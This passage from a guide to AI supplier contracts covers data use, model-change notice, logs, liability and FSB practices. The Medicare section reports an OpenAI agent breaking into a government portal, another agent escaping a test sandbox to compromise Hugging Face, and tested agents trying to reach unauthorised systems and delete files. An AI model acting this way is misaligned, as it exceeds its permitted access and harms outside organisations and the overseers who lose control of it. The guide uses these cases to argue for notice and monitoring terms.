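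Contracts often refer to a policy on the supplier's website "as updated from time to time", which lets the supplier weaken a promise by editing that policy. The insurer should attach a dated copy of the policy to the contract and agree with the supplier that updates cannot reduce the insurer's protection. Large suppliers' published terms let them make such changes, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's both do for zero data retention.

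The table gives wording that a customer could ask for. Standard terms vary, but the last column is fairly typical.

| Term | A strong clause | A usual offer |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | "You and your subprocessors will use our data only to provide this service, and never to train a model." | No training by default on business plans, with separate rules for feedback |
| New subprocessors | "You will give 30 days' notice and say what data each one will receive." | A public list, with email alerts for customers who sign up |
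| Model changes | "You will give 30 days' notice of changes to the model, its standing instructions, filters or tools." | An entry in the release notes, sometimes on the day |
| Fixed versions | "The version we tested will stay available for 90 days after you release its replacement." | Named versions through an API until a retirement date, but seldom in a finished product |
| Incident notice | "You will call our security desk within 24 hours of first suspecting an incident." | Notice "without undue delay" once the supplier confirms a breach of customer data |
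| Logs | "We may export a record of every tool call, with the model version." | Records of logins and settings, often only on the dearest plan |
| Audit and testing | "We may test our own setup at any time, and an auditor may examine the service once a year." | A SOC 2 report, and no attacks without permission |
| Liability | "You will pay up to five times our annual fees for a data breach." | About one year's fees for all claims together |
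| Deletion | "You will delete every copy within 30 days, apart from the exceptions listed here." | About 30 days, with broad legal and safety exceptions |
| Exit | "After a material change we may leave without penalty, and you will keep the service running for 90 days." | A short period in which to download data |

### Data use, subprocessors and deletion

A ban on training can leave a gap if the same contract lets the supplier use data to "improve its services", which could mean either counting clicks or training. The clause should define what the supplier may measure and cover outputs, feedback and embeddings as well as prompts.

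Under the GDPR, a supplier with general permission to use subprocessors has to tell the customer about a new one and give the customer a chance to object. The law doesn't set a number of days for this. It also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't help a software company whose source code was going to a new subprocessor. A contract can extend the same notice to all data. It should also say what happens after an objection. If the supplier can go ahead anyway, the customer should be able to turn off the feature or leave with a refund of anything it has prepaid.

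Cursor's promise to delete a departing customer's data is better than most because it sets a deadline and states its main exception, models already trained on the data. It would be stronger if it also covered subprocessors' copies and required written confirmation of the deletion. A customer can hardly refuse an exception for data the supplier is legally required to keep, but an exception for "legitimate business purposes" would let the supplier keep almost anything.

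### Model changes and fixed versions

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. The report warned that a version change can make an AI system perform worse, and that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible.

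In a notice clause, the definition of a change matters more than the number of days. The definition should cover filters, because removing one can make an assistant much less safe even if the model stays the same. It should also cover fallback models, such as the one Cursor uses when a request triggers Claude Fable's guardrails. Security repairs need an exception, so that a supplier can fix a flaw that attackers are using without waiting 30 days, then tell the customer the same day.

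Staying on one model version keeps the customer's test results relevant for longer. It can also leave the customer more exposed to prompt injection, since newer models have mostly become better at resisting it. And a supplier that rents its model can't promise to keep a version after the developer retires it. A period of overlap is probably the best compromise, because the insurer can rerun its tests on the new version while its staff keep using the old one.

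### Logs and the right to test

The contract should let the insurer export the assistant's logs regularly, because the supplier may be slow to hand them over during a dispute. It should also require the supplier to stop routine deletion of the relevant logs once either side reports an incident.

The customer needs the supplier's permission to run an acceptance test. If the contract gives standing permission to test a separate account, within an agreed limit on traffic, the customer does not have to negotiate again after every model change. The supplier can reasonably refuse to let customers attack shared systems that hold other customers' data.

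### Liability and exit

A liability cap limits what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the insurer pays the supplier £40,000 a year, and a leak exposes the data of 30,000 policyholders. Notifying and supporting them at £8 each would cost £240,000. The insurer would have to pay at least £200,000 of that itself if the cap were one year's fees, or at least £40,000 if it were five years' fees.

Many contracts also exclude "indirect" losses. The two sides may disagree about whether these include the cost of notifying people of a breach, so the clause should list that cost as recoverable. A high liability cap is worth little if the supplier can't pay, so a customer of a small start-up should ask what insurance it holds. Some large AI suppliers promise to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's outputs, but this doesn't cover leaked mail.

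When a customer leaves a supplier, it should be able to take its documents and, in a usable form, the instructions, permission settings and test cases it has probably spent months putting together. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms using outside AI for high-risk work have a plan for switching to another supplier or doing the work by hand. An insurer could test the manual option by turning the assistant off for a day and seeing how far behind its staff fall.

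### Incident notice and the Australian Medicare portal

A typical incident clause covers someone breaking into the supplier's systems and reaching the customer's data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a June 2026 incident in which the intruder was one of OpenAI's own agents, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

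The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

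| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. | 84 |
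| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw. | 88 |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

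If Services Australia had held a contract requiring OpenAI to give notice within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The clause would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because a supplier that hasn't looked at its records doesn't know about the breach. Customers should therefore also ask the supplier to commit to how often it will review what its agents have done. The contract should also name a contact who is always on duty, because a warning sent to a general inbox at 2.42 am may go unread for a day and a half.

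The definition of an incident should include any action an agent takes outside the permissions and systems the customer approved, whether or not an attacker caused it. The supplier could report blocked attempts in a monthly summary and keep the 24-hour deadline for actions that reached data or another system. Otherwise, the customer may receive so many alerts that it stops reading them.

### People who have no contract with the supplier

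Services Australia was not the agent's user, so a contract between OpenAI and another customer would not have entitled it to a warning. The same was true a month later for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported on 21 July that an agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Organisations outside the contract depend on the supplier's willingness to act responsibly and on criminal and privacy law, which legislators mostly wrote with human intruders in mind.

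If the insurer's assistant leaks a claim file, the supplier owes the insurer whatever notice their contract requires. The policyholder has no contract with the supplier. Under data protection law, the insurer normally has to tell the regulator, and also the policyholder if the risk is serious. Under the GDPR, the insurer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, so it needs facts from the supplier quickly.

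If the assistant breaks into another company's system while working for the insurer, the insurer may be held responsible. The contract should specify who warns that company, require the supplier to help identify everyone affected, and allow the insurer to warn them despite any confidentiality terms.

### What the Financial Stability Board advises

The Financial Stability Board's June report lists 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The last covers outside suppliers of AI and recommends that firms write rights to information, access and audit into their contracts, along with terms on data, continuity and termination. Firms can also use pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier share an auditor. The customers agree on a scope, split the cost and all receive the findings. A supplier may accept one pooled audit even if it would refuse 50 separate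 visits. But a pooled audit, like a shared attack test, won't find a mistake in one customer's permissions.

Banks told the FSB that they often couldn't see a model's details, its training data or how the supplier used the banks' data, yet they remained accountable for the results. Certificates and system cards help, but the FSB noted that they are rarely written for finance and may not explain how to connect a model safely to a firm's systems.

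The FSB advised firms that can't get enough information to compensate with extra tests, closer supervision or a narrower use, and to consider not using the product if those aren't enough. One of its examples was an insurer whose model supplier admitted that it didn't fully understand how the model reached its answers. The insurer gave the model to only some of its claims staff, had qualified people check the output and let none of it go straight to customers. These are sensible controls for a product the customer can't inspect, and the supplier doesn't have to agree to anything for the customer to adopt them.

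The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 voluntary practices and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A firm that wants to quote the June text to a supplier should first check that the passage is in the final version. The lawyers Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expect the practices to influence supervisors even though they aren't binding. A bank can therefore tell a supplier that the bank's regulator is likely to ask about audit rights, which is a better argument than the bank's own preference.

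### Industry's objections

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms, generally supported the practices but doubted that its members could carry out all of them. In its reply to the consultation, GFMA (2026) objected that firms may lack the bargaining power to get protective terms from AI suppliers and may have no realistic replacement. Each large developer has its own filters, logs and control settings, so a firm that switches supplier has to rebuild much of its monitoring.

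GFMA also argued that the practices put the work on customers even though suppliers hold the information. It wanted the FSB to encourage suppliers to disclose important model changes promptly. It said that dependence on a few AI companies was a risk to the whole financial system, and that regulators should deal with that risk instead of leaving each firm to manage its own share.

GFMA's members would have to do the extra work, so they have a reason to ask for less of it. Another trade body, UK Finance (2026), which represents British banks, expressed broad support. But the point about bargaining power is convincing, because large banks gain nothing by exaggerating their weakness in public. If they struggle to get these terms, a small business such as a dentist's practice has little chance. The argument about concentration seems only half right, because a bank can prepare for a week without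 the model even if it can't stop its competitors from choosing the same one.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

The customer should decide in advance which changes to the service will require a reassessment, because few people will want to look for problems with a new feature once staff depend on it.

| Change | What may have become worse | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | Resistance to old attacks, or quality of ordinary work | Rerun the saved attacks and a sample of normal tasks. |
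| A new tool | The damage that an injected instruction can do | Ask the agent to break each limit on the tool. |
| A wider permission | The records and accounts that the agent can reach | Log in as the agent and list them. |
| A new data source | The mix of private data and text from strangers | See whether the agent can now also send data out. |
| A new subprocessor | The number of companies that can read the data | Read its terms on storage and training. |
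| New contract terms | Promises that the customer relied on | Compare them with the saved copy. |
| An incident at the supplier | Confidence in a control that failed | Ask for the cause and proof of the repair. |

Most reviews can be small because the insurer only has to recheck what the change could affect. A new data source, for example, doesn't weaken last year's evidence about backups. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the insurer can let the assistant write drafts but block it from sending them until the tests pass.

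Customers can easily miss new AI features in software they already use. Some of the banks in the Financial Stability Board's report read their suppliers' release notes to catch features that nobody has approved. They also reassess suppliers on a schedule, which catches the combined effect of changes that were each too small to trigger a review on their own. Yearly reassessment seems the minimum for an agent that reads private mail.

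### Records to watch between reviews

For an agent, the most useful record is the list of tool calls. The FSB suggests looking for agents that query databases or open customer records beyond what the task requires. Blocked attempts are also worth logging. In a case from the FSB's final report, DIGIT describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. If a similar attempt were blocked after launch, a log of refused actions might be the only sign of it.

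The insurer should also compare the model version in its logs with the one it approved, and watch for new recipients of outgoing mail. A sudden change in answer length or in the number of failed tasks can be an early sign that the supplier has altered something.

Records of human approval show whether the people checking the agent are paying attention. The FSB advises firms to investigate when staff approve everything without changes, or when they override the agent so often that it is clearly unsuited to the job. It also prefers that systems be monitored by people who didn't build them.

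Someone should decide in advance what threshold in each record will trigger action, such as five refused tool calls in an hour. Software can monitor most of these thresholds. GFMA argued that automatic alerts may work better than manual review for low-risk uses, and the evidence on approval fatigue supports this. A person still has to receive the alert and have the authority to stop the agent.

### What a small customer can do on standard terms

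A firm with five employees can't negotiate contract terms with OpenAI or Microsoft. It can only accept them or choose another supplier, but it still has several ways to protect itself.

The firm can choose its plan and settings. For a modest price, a business account usually comes with better terms than a personal one on the use of customer data for training. The firm can also turn off features that store extra copies, block apps it doesn't use, and sign up for alerts about subprocessors and model changes. It should save a dated copy of the terms it accepted.

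A customer can also give the service less data and access. An accountant could remove clients' names before asking for help with a spreadsheet, or let an agent read one folder instead of the whole drive. These limits don't depend on the supplier keeping a promise, and they are often more useful to a small firm than a contract clause it couldn't afford to enforce in court.

Paying monthly gives a firm some of the protection of an exit clause. It often costs more than an annual contract, but the firm can leave within weeks if the supplier changes the terms.

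A small customer can also buy through a stronger intermediary, such as a cloud company, a trade association or an established software firm that has negotiated its own terms with the model developer. The customer should ask whether those terms protect it too, because the intermediary may keep the better terms for itself, and who will be responsible for a failure. Buying this way may also add another company that can read the data.

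Finally, the firm can decline all or part of the product. A solicitor who can't find out where an assistant stores its recordings could use it to draft letters but keep it out of client meetings. If the supplier won't say in writing whether it trains on confidential files, the firm should find another way to do any work that would require uploading them.
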